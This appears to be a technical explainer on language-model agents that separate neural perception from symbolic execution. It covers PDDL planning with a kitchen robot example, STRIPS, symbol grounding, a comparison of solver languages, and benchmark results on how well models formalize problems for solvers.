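# Separating Neural Perception from Symbolic Execution in Language-Model Agents

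## What it means to separate perception from execution

Some AI agents split their work between a neural model and an ordinary program. An agent here is a system that chooses actions in an environment over several steps to reach a goal, such as a household robot or software that fills in web forms. The neural model, a network trained on a large body of data, turns images and text into symbols, which are short formal statements such as `inside(apple, drawer)`. It is usually a language model, which predicts text, or a vision-language model, which also takes images as input. The program, called the executor, then applies fixed rules to those statements to do the planning, arithmetic or logic. It can be a planner, a logic or constraint solver, or a code interpreter.

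Separating perception from execution means that the executor receives only the symbols the neural model produces, not the photograph or the user's sentence, so anything the model leaves out is unavailable to every later step. *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues, 2026) describes a household agent whose two halves meet at a "narrow symbolic interface". In the first half, a vision-language model explores a simulated home, choosing which surfaces to inspect and which containers to open, until the agent has the facts the task requires. The second half then receives only the list of facts and a lookup table that ties each name to one particular object, so that "apple" refers to a specific apple.

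An end-to-end model has no boundary between perception and execution. It takes a camera image and outputs the next action, and the cycle repeats once that action is carried out. *NS-VLA* (2026), a paper on robot control, gives a formula for each approach. An end-to-end robot policy learns by imitation, and training minimizes ℓ(π(oₜ, x), aₜ), the mismatch between the output of the network π and the action aₜ that a demonstrator took at time t. The network's inputs are the camera image oₜ and the instruction x. The neurosymbolic counterpart is y = Exec(Parse(x)), which parses the input into symbols and then executes them. A person can print out and read the result of Parse(x), while the imitation formula has no corresponding term.

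The second formula also has no time index *t*. It describes one parse and one run, and a kitchen can change between the two. *NS-VLA* accordingly credits the approach with symbols and composition but not with control. An agent built this way must either parse again as things change or rely on them staying the same. Albinhassan and colleagues' agent does the latter, committing to a single estimate of the starting state and returning a complete plan.

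They split the work because an end-to-end model mixes two kinds of mistake. It may write a fluent plan around an object it has never seen, or perceive everything correctly and then pick an action that is impossible at that moment. Both errors enter the same running history, which later steps build on. With the split, every plan is executable if the rules are right and the names refer to the right objects, but the rules can't recover an object, such as an apple, that the vision-language model failed to notice.

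### A kitchen in symbols

A robot is standing at a kitchen table. An apple is in a closed drawer, and the fridge is also closed. Someone asks the robot to put a chilled apple on the table.

A predicate is a named property or relation that is true or false of given objects. The symbolic state is the list of predicates that the agent holds to be true at a moment, and for this kitchen it could be:

```
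robot-at(table)
hand-empty
inside(apple, drawer)
closed(drawer)
closed(fridge)
```

The goal is a list of the same kind: `on(apple, table)` and `chilled(apple)`.

These five facts leave out nearly everything about a real kitchen. The predicates can't express that the drawer sticks or that the apple is rotten, for example. Coverage, the share of real situations that the chosen symbols and rules can express, is small here. The third line, `inside(apple, drawer)`, raises a subtler problem. A robot at the table can't see into a closed drawer, so it has no evidence for this fact until it opens the drawer. Planners ordinarily treat any fact missing from the state as false, so without that line the planner will report that no plan exists. Deciding which predicates hold, and which real object each name refers to, is called grounding, and the planner can do none of it.

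The executor also needs an action model: explicit rules for when each action is possible and what it changes. The standard notation is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which Drew McDermott and colleagues developed in 1998 so that rival planners could compete on the same problems. A PDDL task comes in two files. The domain file holds the predicates and actions, and stays the same for every errand in this kitchen. The problem file holds the objects, the starting state and the goal of one errand. PDDL moves the opening bracket, so `inside(apple, drawer)` becomes `(inside apple drawer)`. Here is one action from the domain file:

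```
(:action take-out
  :parameters (?o - item ?c - container)
  :precondition (and (robot-at ?c)
                     (open ?c)
                     (inside ?o ?c)
                     (hand-empty))
  :effect (and (holding ?o)
               (not (inside ?o ?c))
               (not (hand-empty))))
```

- The `:action` line gives the action its name.
- The `:parameters` line declares two blanks. A question mark signals a variable, and the word after the dash restricts what can fill it. The planner may try the apple with the drawer or the apple with the fridge, but never the apple with the table, because the table is not a container.
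- The four lines from `:precondition` on list what must already be true: the robot is at the container, the container is open, the object is inside it, and the robot's hand is free.
- The `:effect` lines list what changes. The robot now holds the object. Each line with `not` removes a fact: the object is no longer in the container, and the hand is no longer empty.

Each action a has a set of preconditions, pre(a), a set of facts it makes true, add(a), and a set of facts it removes, del(a). In Albinhassan and colleagues' formal definition, the action is possible in state s when pre(a) ⊆ s, and it produces the state (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a). The planner has no other rules for how actions change the world. In the starting state, the robot can't take the apple out of the drawer because only two of the four preconditions hold. Once it has gone to the drawer and opened it, all four hold, and taking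 the apple produces the state `robot-at(drawer)`, `open(drawer)`, `closed(fridge)`, `holding(apple)`. The fridge stays closed because the action doesn't add or remove any facts about it.

The designer also has to define "chilled". For example, they might add an action `chill` that makes `chilled(apple)` true if the apple is inside the closed fridge, without modeling temperature or time. With similar rules for moving, opening, closing and putting down, the shortest plan has twelve actions: go to the drawer, open it, take the apple out, go to the fridge, open it, put the apple in, close it, chill, open it again, take the apple out, go to the table, put the apple down. The planner finds this sequence by searching through the states that the rules allow.

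### STRIPS and the grounding problem

The add-and-delete scheme dates back at least to Nilsson and Fikes (1970), who described *STRIPS*, a problem solver for robots at the Stanford Research Institute. They represented the world as a set of logical statements and each action as an "operator" with a name, preconditions and effects. The effects consist of an add list and a delete list, which give the statements that the action adds and removes.

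Their convention for effects avoided a practical difficulty. An earlier system by Cordell Green treated all of planning as one theorem to prove, and it needed a special axiom for every relation that an action leaves unchanged. If the robot walks across the room, for example, the system may have to prove after each step that the box is still where it was. Researchers call this the frame problem. Nilsson and Fikes chose to name only the relations that an operator affects and to assume that all others persist, so nobody has to specify that the fridge above stays closed. They also asked readers to distinguish an operator from the routine behind it. Applying an operator changes a list of statements during planning, while running the routine moves the robot, so a `take-out` action can be correct on the list even if the gripper drops the apple.

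STRIPS can't plan until someone or something supplies an initial world model. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, makes a general argument from the question of what connects a word in such a model, like BOX, to an actual box. He defines a symbol system as one that manipulates tokens by explicit rules based only on the tokens' shapes, while people outside the system can read a meaning into the whole. The kitchen planner meets this definition, since it would return the same plan if `x17` replaced `apple` in both files. Harnad compares such a system to a person trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where each entry leads only to more entries and never to what the words mean.

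Harnad proposed connecting a base layer of names to the senses. If a system can reliably pick out horses and stripes from what it sees, then "zebra" can be defined as "horse" and "stripes", and a system that has never seen a zebra could recognize one. He suggested neural networks as the mechanism for learning the base layer. He opposed a modular version of this design, though it resembles the agents described above. He thought that people who treat the symbolic part as a self-contained module with sensors attached badly underestimate how hard it is to pick out the things that symbols refer to. His own hybrid has no autonomous symbolic level.

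The grounding problem should worry engineers less than it might seem. Harnad grants in a footnote that it is strictly a problem for models of the mind, and that a machine that performs well doesn't need symbols with intrinsic meaning, though he expects grounding to improve performance in robotics and machine vision. Agent builders use "grounding" more narrowly, to mean getting the predicates and references right. A system can do that well or badly even if no one has settled what intrinsic meaning its symbols have.

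In another footnote, Harnad regards the frame problem as a symptom of ungrounded symbols. The programmer has to guess in advance every contingency that might matter, and the list has no practical end. The STRIPS convention keeps track of facts that somebody thought to include, but it doesn't help with contingencies that nobody anticipated, such as the sticking drawer.

### Yi's question-answering system

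The clearest early case of the split is a system that uses two neural parsers and one executor to answer questions about pictures. Yi, Wu and colleagues (2018) present it in *Neural-Symbolic VQA* and test it mainly on CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated images of simple solids with questions that take several steps to answer.

The scene parser turns the picture into a table with one row of attributes per object. One network outlines each object and labels its colour, material, size and shape, and the system discards any outline that scores below 0.9. A second network estimates each object's position in space from the outlined object and the full picture. The whole scene fits in less than 100 bytes, whereas a competing neural system had to store at least 20,000 bytes per image.

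The question parser, a separate network, translates the English question into a sequence of operations. In a variant of the test with scenes from Minecraft, the question of which direction the closest creature is facing becomes `scene, filter_creature, filter_closest, unique, query_direction`. The executor involves no learning. It is a set of Python functions, one per operation, each working on the output of the one before. `scene` returns every object in the table, `filter_creature` keeps the creatures, `filter_closest` keeps the nearest of them, `unique` takes the single object out of the list, and `query_direction` returns its direction. If the parser produces a sequence in which one function's output is the wrong type for the next, the executor raises an error and the system picks an answer at random.

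Yi and colleagues trained the scene parser on 4,000 generated images. They first trained the question parser on 270 questions paired with their correct programs, three from each of CLEVR's 90 question families. They then trained it on a larger set of questions, using only whether the final answer was right as feedback. The system reached 99.8% accuracy, compared with 92.6% for people. With only 90 programs, accuracy was 74.4%, so it depends heavily on how well questions are translated into programs, even when the executor makes no mistakes.

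Another of their experiments shows a weakness and a benefit of the split. They trained the system on images in which cubes came only in four colours and cylinders only in another four, then tested it with the colours swapped. Accuracy fell from 99.8% to 63.9%, lower than any of the four end-to-end or partly neural systems they compared, which scored between 68.7% and 78.8%. An exact executor can still give wrong answers if the table is wrong. But the table also made it easy to find the fault, which was that the scene parser had learned to infer shape from colour. Yi and colleagues put in a shape recognizer that worked on grey-scale images and left the question parser and the executor unchanged. Accuracy on the swapped colours rose to 98.4%.

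The system did much worse on questions that people wrote freely. Its best score on these was 67.8%, and when both systems had 18,000 training programs, it performed about as well as its main rival (67.0% against 66.6%). The designers had written the Python functions to cover the logic of CLEVR's questions. When people use their own words, the parser can fail to interpret the question, or the answer can require something that no function computes. Yi and colleagues acknowledged that building structured representations for truly novel situations remained an open challenge.

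### What language models changed

Yi's object detector had 48 categories, one for each combination of three shapes, two materials and eight colours, and it needed training images with every object outlined. Using it in a kitchen would have required new categories and new outlined images. Current vision-language models recognize apples, drawers and many other objects without task-specific training, and Albinhassan and colleagues used openly available ones unmodified. Developers can therefore choose symbols to suit the task instead of being limited to the categories in a detector's training set.

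The other change is that language models write formal code. Yi's question parser could produce only one small language, invented by its designers. Yang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*, survey systems in which a general language model translates ordinary text into whatever the executor accepts. Logic-LM and LINC produce logical formulas for a logic solver, PAL produces Python for an interpreter, and LLM+P produces PDDL for a planner. *From Natural Language to Executable Narsese* (2026) does the same for a reasoning program called NARS. It calls this translation a kind of perception, because NARS can reach the right answer only if the translation has preserved enough of the text's structure.

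When reading counts as perception, perception can fail on text alone. Suppose the model translates the request for a chilled apple into the goal `on(apple, table)` and drops `chilled(apple)`. The planner then returns a valid five-step plan that puts a warm apple on the table. This is a translation error, a formal statement that differs in meaning from the text or scene it was meant to capture. The executor can't detect the error because it never receives the original request.

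Hao (2025), in *Simulation to Rules*, found that vision-language models write problem files satisfactorily but struggle with domain files, which contain the rules and usually require human expertise or trial and error in the environment. *Vision Language Models Cannot Plan, but Can They Formalize?* (2025) compared five ways of producing PDDL from images and found that models did far better writing the problem for a planner than writing the plan themselves. Weaker models mostly made mistakes about relations between objects, such as what is inside what, which stronger models largely avoided.

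### Who holds the control flow

Neurosymbolic systems can be classified in several ways, and there is no agreed scheme, according to *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026). Henry Kautz's 2020 list of six types is among the most cited. Kautz labels Yi's system Neuro|Symbolic, the type in which a network turns raw input such as pixels into a data structure for a symbolic reasoner. For someone building an agent, it is more useful to ask which part determines the control flow, meaning what happens next.

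*PDDL-ART* (2026) summarizes LLM+P as a fixed sequence of steps. The language model writes a problem file, a classical planner solves it, and the plan is translated back into ordinary language. A neural model that writes the problem but takes no part in solving it is a formalizer.

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, think a one-way pipeline wastes the model's vast store of approximate knowledge by using it only as a translator, and hardly deserves the name neurosymbolic. In their design, the model proposes a whole plan, external critics test it, and any objections go back to the model for another try. In a travel-planning version, *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework* (2024), a controlling program takes over whenever a critic finds a fault, and the loop ends when every critic accepts the plan or after ten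 rounds. The test scores behind "can't plan" come from models such as GPT-4 and are now out of date, but the design doesn't depend on them. Sound critics reject every bad plan, however poor the model, but they can't supply a good plan that the model never proposes, a limit that *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (2024) states.

An ordinary program can also control the agent, calling a neural model when it needs one. Such a call is a neural function, which takes an input such as an image and returns a value. A program searching a kitchen for an apple might loop over the drawers, open each one and call `contains_apple(image)`. Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Behavior as Code*, build agents this way in Python, so the interpreter keeps track of the current pass of the loop rather than leaving this to the model's memory of the conversation. *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives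 with Rulemapping* (2026) applies the same pattern to online hate speech. Its symbolic system breaks up the problem and assigns narrow subtasks to neural modules.

Qi and colleagues contrast their design with the more familiar agent, in which the model chooses every step and uses programs as tools. The model may or may not call a planner for the apple errand. It also receives all the input, including images and sentences, so perception and execution are separated only inside each tool call.

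| Arrangement | What the neural model does | What the symbolic part does | Who holds control flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model formalizes, solver solves | Writes the state and goal as a formal problem | Finds the plan or answer | A fixed pipeline; the solver chooses every action |
| Model proposes, checker accepts or rejects | Writes candidate plans and revises them | Tests each candidate and returns objections | The loop around the model, which stops on acceptance or when the budget runs out |
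| Program runs and calls neural functions | Answers narrow questions put to it by the program | Runs the steps, loops and branches | The program |
| Model stays in charge and uses symbolic tools | Chooses each step, including whether to use a tool | Computes what the model requests | The model |

A real system can span more than one row. In the household agent of Albinhassan and colleagues, a language model also writes the plan, one fragment of text at a time. At each fragment, the PDDL rules exclude every continuation that could not become an action possible in the current state, and a search program compares the remaining plans. Both sides of the interface therefore contain a neural network, but the one that plans works from the symbolic state, not from direct observations of the kitchen.

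## Choosing the symbolic language and its vocabulary

The kitchen robot's rules were in PDDL, but a designer could have used another formal language or different predicates. The designer makes both choices before the agent processes any images. The vocabulary limits what the neural model can describe, and the executor can derive only what the language can express.

### What each language can state

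| Language | What a program contains | Good for | What the executor guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDDL | Actions, a starting state and a goal | Finding a sequence of steps | Every step is possible under the rules, and the last one reaches the goal |
| Prolog | Facts and if-then rules | Working out what follows from known facts | Each answer follows from the rules, though the search may never end |
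| Answer set programming (ASP) | If-then rules with exceptions | Rules of thumb that a new fact can overturn | The answer is a set of facts that obeys every rule |
| First-order logic | Statements with "all", "some" and "not" | Proving a conclusion from premises | A proof is valid, though the search for one may never end |
| Constraints and SMT | Unknowns and conditions on them | Timetables, quantities, arrangements | A solution meets every condition; the solver can often prove that none exists |
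| Python | Instructions to carry out in order | Anything a computer can calculate | The program runs as written; nothing checks that its output is a solution |

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, such as Z3, takes a set of logical and numerical conditions and looks for values that make them all true.

Suppose someone wants the chilled apple by six o'clock, and an apple needs 40 minutes in the fridge. An SMT program can include the condition `t_out - t_in >= 40` and let the solver find the times. The basic form of PDDL has no clock, so the `chill` action treated cooling as a single step. Later versions add numbers and durations, but not every planner supports them. SMT, however, has no built-in actions. To plan the errand, a programmer must write a copy of every fact for every time step, plus conditions stating that the closed fridge stays closed unless an action opens it. Needing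 these conditions brings back the frame problem that STRIPS avoided.

ASP handles exceptions well. The rule `cold(F) :- fridge(F), not unplugged(F)` means that a fridge is cold unless there is reason to think it is unplugged. If `unplugged(fridge)` is added later, the conclusion no longer holds. Logicians call this nonmonotonic reasoning. In the classical logic behind Z3, the program would have to state that the fridge is plugged in before it could follow that the fridge is cold. *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (2026) measured the difference on BoardgameQA, a set of questions whose rules can contradict one another. A language model writing ASP got 82.1% right, compared with 60.1% with SMT. The SMT version answered "unknown" to 72.5% of the questions, although that was the correct answer for only about a third.

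Logic programs also cannot directly express some statements. For example, a Prolog rule has no direct way to say "Some basketball players are not American", because the sentence is about an unnamed person. In *Intermediate Languages Matter*, Beiser, Penz and Musliu (2025) compared several languages but left logic programs out of their tests on FOLIO, a set of partly expert-written logic problems, because they judged its content effectively impossible to encode in standard logic programming.

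Python can express all of this, but it gives the weakest guarantee, because the model has to write the search as well as the problem. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,000 programs by three reasoning models, which write out a long train of thought before they answer. In 85% of cases, the model began solving the problem in that text before writing the program. Most programs then searched for the answer again, but 47, all in Python, just printed an answer the model had already worked out. In 19 of those, the answer was wrong. When the model had worked out a wrong answer but the program did its own search, 32% of programs still found the right one.

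Placeholders are a fairly simple remedy for some tasks. On two scheduling tasks, Amonkar and colleagues replaced every name and time with a placeholder and supplied the real values only when the program ran. The models then used 97% less text for solving the problems, with no loss of accuracy.

### How reliably models write it

A program has to run and give the right answer. If a share r of the programs run, and a share c of those give the right answer, overall accuracy is r × c. Either share can be low for a given language.

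Beiser and colleagues tested four notations with seven models on two sets of deduction problems. First-order logic averaged 65.3%, the same logic written in the syntax of a Python library averaged 60.4%, ASP averaged 53.9%, and a rule language called Pyke averaged 45.8%. Both first-order versions went to the same theorem prover, so the five-point gap between them is due to either notation or chance (the standard errors are 2.5 and 2.9 points). The ranking changed from model to model. ASP averaged under 7% with the small Llama-8B but 88.8% with DeepSeek-R1, which had room for long reasoning, and there it scored higher than the other three notations.

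Models seem to do best in languages they have seen often. In *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues (2025) found that Python beat Z3 code in 15 of 24 pairings of model and task, even though Z3 is designed for such problems. In the 2026 tests by Amonkar and colleagues, a newer model, Qwen3.8-27B, solved 95% of a set of logic puzzles in Python and 59% in Z3. Many of its Z3 programs crashed because they called functions that don't exist. On block-stacking problems, which require planning, GPT-OSS-120B did better with PDDL (52% solved) than with Python (34%), but only the PDDL prompt included a reference problem file.

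Documentation can partly make up for a model's unfamiliarity with a language. *LLMs as ASP Programmers* found that models did better with SMT than with ASP on constraint puzzles, and attributed this mainly to the amount of Z3 code in training data. ASP overtook SMT when the prompt included a compact ASP reference, although the SMT prompt had no equivalent reference.

How accurately a model writes PDDL depends a lot on how much of it the model has to write. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, asked six models to translate video game testers' informal goals into a fixed vocabulary. All six got more than 92% right, and the best reached 96%. The remaining failures came from ambiguous wording and from things the game's PDDL model couldn't represent. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) cites much lower figures for the Planetarium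 benchmark, where only 24.8% to 34.2% of the PDDL had the correct meaning, even though a high share had valid syntax. The models and tests differ, so the comparison is rough. Still, a model that writes only the goal has fewer chances to make mistakes than one that also has to describe the starting state.

### What the vocabulary leaves out

The kitchen vocabulary has `open` and `closed`. A drawer pulled out a few centimetres fits neither, but the vision-language model has to label it as one or the other. If the label is `open(drawer)`, the planner skips the opening step and the gripper may not fit through the gap. If it is `closed(drawer)`, the robot pulls on a partly open drawer, which probably does no harm. A designer who doesn't want a third predicate can instruct the model to label ambiguous drawers as closed.

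If the drawer holds two apples and one is bruised, the planner treats them as interchangeable and may well serve the bruised one. Both apples satisfy `on(apple, table)` and `chilled(apple)` equally well, so either choice is correct under the planner's rules.

Adding predicates, such as `ajar` for the drawer and `bruised` for the apple, improves coverage but also gives the vision-language model more judgments to make. In a larger kitchen with ten items and five containers, `inside` can be true or false of 50 pairs. In general, a predicate with k blanks and n candidates for each blank creates nᵏ possible facts. Adding `bruised` requires ten more judgments, and adding `touching`, which applies to pairs of items, requires 45. If the model gets each of those 45 right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, the chance that it gets them all right is about 64%.

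The effect on the planner depends on whether actions can change the new fact. Five containers that are each open or closed have 2⁵ = 32 combined conditions. Adding `ajar` as a third condition raises this to 3⁵ = 243, so the planner may have to search through many more states. Adding `bruised` barely affects the search if no action bruises or heals an apple, because the same apples are bruised in every state the planner considers. Both kinds of predicate add perception work, but only the kind that actions change can add much search time.

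A larger vocabulary also gives the model more names to get wrong. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that an undeclared object, an inconsistently used predicate or a missing starting fact can make a problem invalid or unsolvable. In *PDDLCoder* (2026), a pipeline using DeepSeek v4 Flash, a current model, failed to write valid PDDL for 34 test problems, usually because an action had a non-existent predicate or a badly defined name.

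### Where a solver helps and where it hurts

Formalizing a task can make results worse, even with a good language and vocabulary. *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (He and Wang, 2025) compared step-by-step reasoning in text with code that a solver runs, using GPT-4o and the much smaller CodeLlama-13B. Both models are old, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do, but the pattern across tasks is useful.

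Their five datasets cover three kinds of problem:

- GSM8K consists of school arithmetic in words. GSM-Reversed gives the answer and hides one of the inputs, and GSM-Hard swaps in numbers of up to seven digits.
- ZebraLogic consists of puzzles about who lives in which house, with clues such as "the doctor is Peter".
- EntailmentBank asks science questions, each with a list of facts that the model has to chain together.

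GPT-4o's accuracy, without a worked example of solver code in the prompt, was as follows:

| Dataset | Reasoning in text | Prolog | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.6% | 85.8% | 87.7% |
| GSM-Reversed | 90.3% | 76.2% | 87.6% |
| GSM-Hard | 69.1% | 71.3% | 75.7% |
| ZebraLogic | 28.2% | 28.9% | 38.1% |
| EntailmentBank | 81.8% | 27.4% | Not tested |

Text did better than code on ordinary arithmetic, where the reasoning is short and much of the meaning is in the wording, but code did better on GSM-Hard because an interpreter handles large numbers as easily as small ones.

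The gains on the Zebra puzzles were modest until He and Wang added one worked example in a declarative style, meaning code that states the conditions and leaves the search to the solver. Their example copies each clue into a comment and puts the matching condition on the next line. The clue about the doctor becomes a condition that `doctor` and `Peter` have the same house number. With this example in the prompt, GPT-4o's score rose to 71.7% in Python and 58.8% in Prolog. Without it, the model tended to write step-by-step instructions that skipped parts of the reasoning, and its Prolog had many unnecessary predicates. CodeLlama-13B scored 35.2% with the Python example, higher than GPT-4o scored when reasoning in text.

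The size of the puzzles explains most of this. With H houses and F features there are (H!)ᶠ possible arrangements, where H! is the number of ways to order H things. Four houses and four features give 331,776 arrangements, and GPT-4o solved 12.5% of these puzzles in text and 75% with declarative Python. Six houses and six features give about 1.4 × 10¹⁷, and GPT-4o solved none of those in text and 12.5% with Python. A solver tries a value and backs up whenever it finds a conflict, as many times as necessary. GPT-4o often didn't back up. In one puzzle it had established only that Eric and Peter lived in houses 1 and 2, and it put Eric in house 1 with no reason to prefer that order.

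The choice of language can also affect how large a puzzle the solver can handle, even when both languages can state the same puzzle. The Prolog programs ran out of memory on eight of the 25 puzzle sizes and solved nothing at those sizes, while Python solved some puzzles at each of the eight.

EntailmentBank shows the opposite case. One question asks which measurement is best expressed in light-years, and one of the supplied facts is that stars are light-years apart. GPT-4o answered "the distance between stars" when it reasoned in text. When it wrote Prolog, it translated the fact as `located_apart(stars, light_years)` but wrote no rule connecting "apart" with distance. The rule it did write looks for a measure of how far an object moves, so the program can return only distance moved and distance travelled. A Prolog program can't use a connection that nobody wrote down, even one that readers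 make without noticing.

Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2025), in *Non-Interactive Symbolic-Aided Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning*, saw the same effect without any solver. They prompted models to reason in text using only numbered rules from the problem. This helped on three of four datasets but did worse than free reasoning on FOLIO. On a FOLIO question about Djokovic, a model reasoning freely used the fact that he is a famous athlete, which the problem didn't state. Whether using outside knowledge is an advantage depends on the task. A household robot needs it, while a program that checks eligibility against a written policy probably shouldn't use it.

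### What retries fix

He and Wang returned each syntax error to the model and let it try again, up to ten attempts in all. When GPT-4o was given no example, this raised its Prolog score on GSM-Hard from 49% to 71%. Its Python score rose only from 75% to 76%, because most of the Python programs ran the first time. On 160 mid-sized Zebra puzzles, GPT-4o gained at most two points in either language.

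Retries therefore matter most for an unfamiliar language or a weak model. With retries, CodeLlama-13B's Python score on the same puzzles rose from 32% to 41%. Retries can't help when a program runs but gives the wrong answer, because the model gets no error message. In the 2025 comparison by Amonkar and colleagues, up to five revisions removed most crashes and most cases in which the solver found no solution. The remaining wrong answers came mainly from constraints the model had miscopied or misunderstood.

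### Newer reasoning models

That 2025 comparison also comes closest to repeating He and Wang's test with reasoning models. It tests models including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on three scheduling tasks and ZebraLogic. Solving the problem directly in text beat writing a program in 12 of 16 pairings of reasoning model and task. Accuracy with programs also fell as problems grew. In 10 of 12 pairings, it was less than half as high on the fifth of problems with the most constraints as on the fifth with the fewest.

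The 2026 tests by Amonkar and colleagues recorded the answers that models reached in text before writing their programs, though the tests weren't designed to compare the two methods. On 100 Zebra puzzles, Qwen3.8-27B reached a full answer in text every time and got 96 right, while its Python programs solved 95. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, all 97 text answers that a script could check were right, and its Z3 programs solved 94. Neither model showed a gain like GPT-4o's 43 points from declarative Python, because both can do the search themselves.

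Models still have to search for solutions, and the text they generated to do so grew from 532 tokens (words or parts of words) on the smallest third of the Zebra puzzles to 4,148 on the largest third. The case for a solver now rests more on very large problems, on running cost, and on the guarantee, which matters when a wrong answer has serious consequences. The problem of unstated knowledge may also have eased, since a stronger model can write down more of the missing rules, but it has to notice that they are missing.

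### Letting the system choose the solver

A system can use different symbolic languages for different problems. The one in *Adaptive LLM-Symbolic Reasoning via Dynamic Logical Solver Composition* (Xu, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) chooses a language for each question. A language model first splits the input into separate questions and labels each with a type of reasoning. A router then sends if-then rules to Pyke, first-order logic to the prover Prover9, arrangement puzzles to the constraint tool MiniZinc, and mixed logical and numerical conditions to Z3. The model writes a program in the chosen solver's language, and the solver works out the answer.

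Xu and colleagues tested this on a mixture of five datasets, including ordering puzzles and the matching of patients to clinical trials. With GPT-4o, the system chose the expected solver 98% of the time and answered 92.1% of the questions correctly. GPT-4o reasoning in text scored at most 75.1%, even when the prompt named the type of reasoning. With solvers assigned at random, accuracy dropped to 29%. On prompts that combined three unrelated problems, the system got all three right 54.4% of the time, compared with 38.2% for the best text method.

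The 98% is less impressive than it looks because each dataset had one designated solver and the datasets are easy to tell apart, so the router mostly had to recognize a familiar format. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks are relatively controlled. A request from a kitchen may not resemble any one problem type. None of their four solvers is a planner, though the design allows for more solvers.

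Choosing a solver was also easier than writing in its language. Qwen-2.5-7B picked the expected solver 97.7% of the time but answered only 12.6% of the questions correctly, because it couldn't write the solvers' languages. Training it on about 5,000 examples based on GPT-4o's translations raised its accuracy to 50.1%. Even GPT-4o did worse on FOLIO with a solver (69.1%) than in text (76.0%). Xu and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of translating into first-order logic, but Nguyen and colleagues' Djokovic example suggests that missing background knowledge also contributes.

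### Which parts to formalize

A practical test is to imagine giving the written facts and rules to a careful person who has never been in a kitchen. If that person could solve the problem with enough time and paper, the problem is a candidate for a solver. If they would have to ask what a word means or what people usually do, the neural model should handle that part and pass on its conclusion as a single predicate.

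To be worth formalizing, a problem that passes this test should also involve a large search, exact calculation, or a need to check every step against fixed rules. The apple errand qualifies if the order of opening, carrying and closing matters, or if the robot must never attempt an impossible action. Picking up an apple from an open bowl probably doesn't qualify.

No short list of rules settles whether a bruised apple is good enough to serve. The vision-language model can instead output `servable(apple)` from an image of the apple, and the planner's goal can require that fact. This takes one judgment per apple, whereas separate predicates for bruises, mould and wrinkles would take three and still need a rule for combining them. For the same reason, it makes sense to start with only the predicates that the goal and the actions need, and to add another when its absence causes a failure.

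## Turning what the agent sees into a symbolic state

Once the designer has chosen the predicates, the agent must determine which are true in the room. Suppose the kitchen robot has taken four photographs from different positions and, for now, that the drawer is open, so the apple is visible. A vision-language model must translate those photographs into statements such as `inside(apple, drawer)`.

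### From photographs to facts

The model first lists the objects and gives each a type. For example, the apple is an item and the drawer is a container. The pipeline in *SYMBOLIZER* (2026) extracts the objects first and then gives the model that list to use when generating the facts, so an object missing from the list can't appear in any fact.

The same apple may show up in three of the four photographs, and the model has to give it one name. If it writes `apple1` and `apple2`, a robot told to chill every apple will look for one that doesn't exist. If there are two apples and the model treats them as one, the robot will leave one unchilled. Naming is harder when objects look alike than when each has its own colour. *ViPlan* (Merler, Dainese and colleagues, 2025) avoided the problem in a simulated house by drawing labelled boxes, such as "book_1", around identical objects. Objects in real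 kitchens have no such labels, so a robot there would make naming mistakes that *ViPlan*'s scores don't include.

The model next identifies the objects' properties and relations. It can write out the facts it sees or answer a yes-no question about each possible fact, with a template turning `open(drawer)` into "Is the drawer open?" Researchers often call the result a scene graph. Each object is a point in the graph, and each relation is a labelled arrow, such as one marked "inside" from the apple to the drawer. A scene graph holds nearly the same information as the starting state in a PDDL problem file.

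The agent then commits to a list of facts, and the planner treats everything else as false. A photograph is not enough to determine whether some predicates are true. A cold apple looks just like a warm one, so `chilled(apple)` has to come from a thermometer or from a record that the robot chilled it. *PDDL-ART* includes a robot task that ends with screwing a cap back on, so the start and the goal look the same. Its experiments test whether a model can recognize when an image can't determine a predicate's truth and call a suitable tool instead.

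### Scoring a symbolic state

Precision and recall measure how good a list of facts is. Precision is the share of listed facts that are true, and recall is the share of true facts that are listed. If five facts describe the kitchen and the model writes four, three of them correct, precision is 75% and recall is 60%.

In *Vision Language Models Cannot Plan, but Can They Formalize?*, Muyu He and colleagues expect low recall to prevent the planner from finding a plan, and low precision to make plans inefficient. They are right about recall. If the model omits `hand-empty`, for example, the kitchen robot can never pick anything up. But low precision can do more damage than they suggest. If the model wrongly adds `chilled(apple)`, the planner returns a short, valid plan that skips the fridge. This kind of error can be harder to notice than a missing fact, which often causes an obvious failure.

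### Five ways to write the problem file

Muyu He and colleagues compared five formalizers. Each one received photographs, an instruction and a finished domain file, and had to write the problem file for a planner:

- **Direct file:** the model writes the problem file in one call.
- **Caption:** the model first describes the scene in ordinary language, covering the objects, how many there are, their positions and their properties. It then writes the file with the caption in view.
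- **Scene graph:** the model goes through the types and predicates in the domain file, listing the objects and facts it sees. A second call translates the list into PDDL and adds the goal.
- **Check all at once:** the model names the objects, and a program generates every possible fact about them. The model marks each one true or false in a single call. A last call writes the goal and may correct the facts.
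- **Check one at a time:** this works the same way, except that each possible fact gets its own call.

As a baseline, the model skipped PDDL and wrote the sequence of actions itself.

They used three sets of tasks. The first is an existing set of ten block-stacking problems, each with a single clean computer-generated image. The second has 102 problems with real coloured blocks, whose solutions average 12 steps. They stacked the blocks in a laboratory, swept a camera on a robot arm around them and kept four frames per problem. These photographs have blur, odd colours and blocks hiding one another. The third set has 150 household tasks from a simulator called ALFRED, such as heating a meal in a microwave, typically with four to six images each. The images for each household task together show everything the planner needs, but no single image does.

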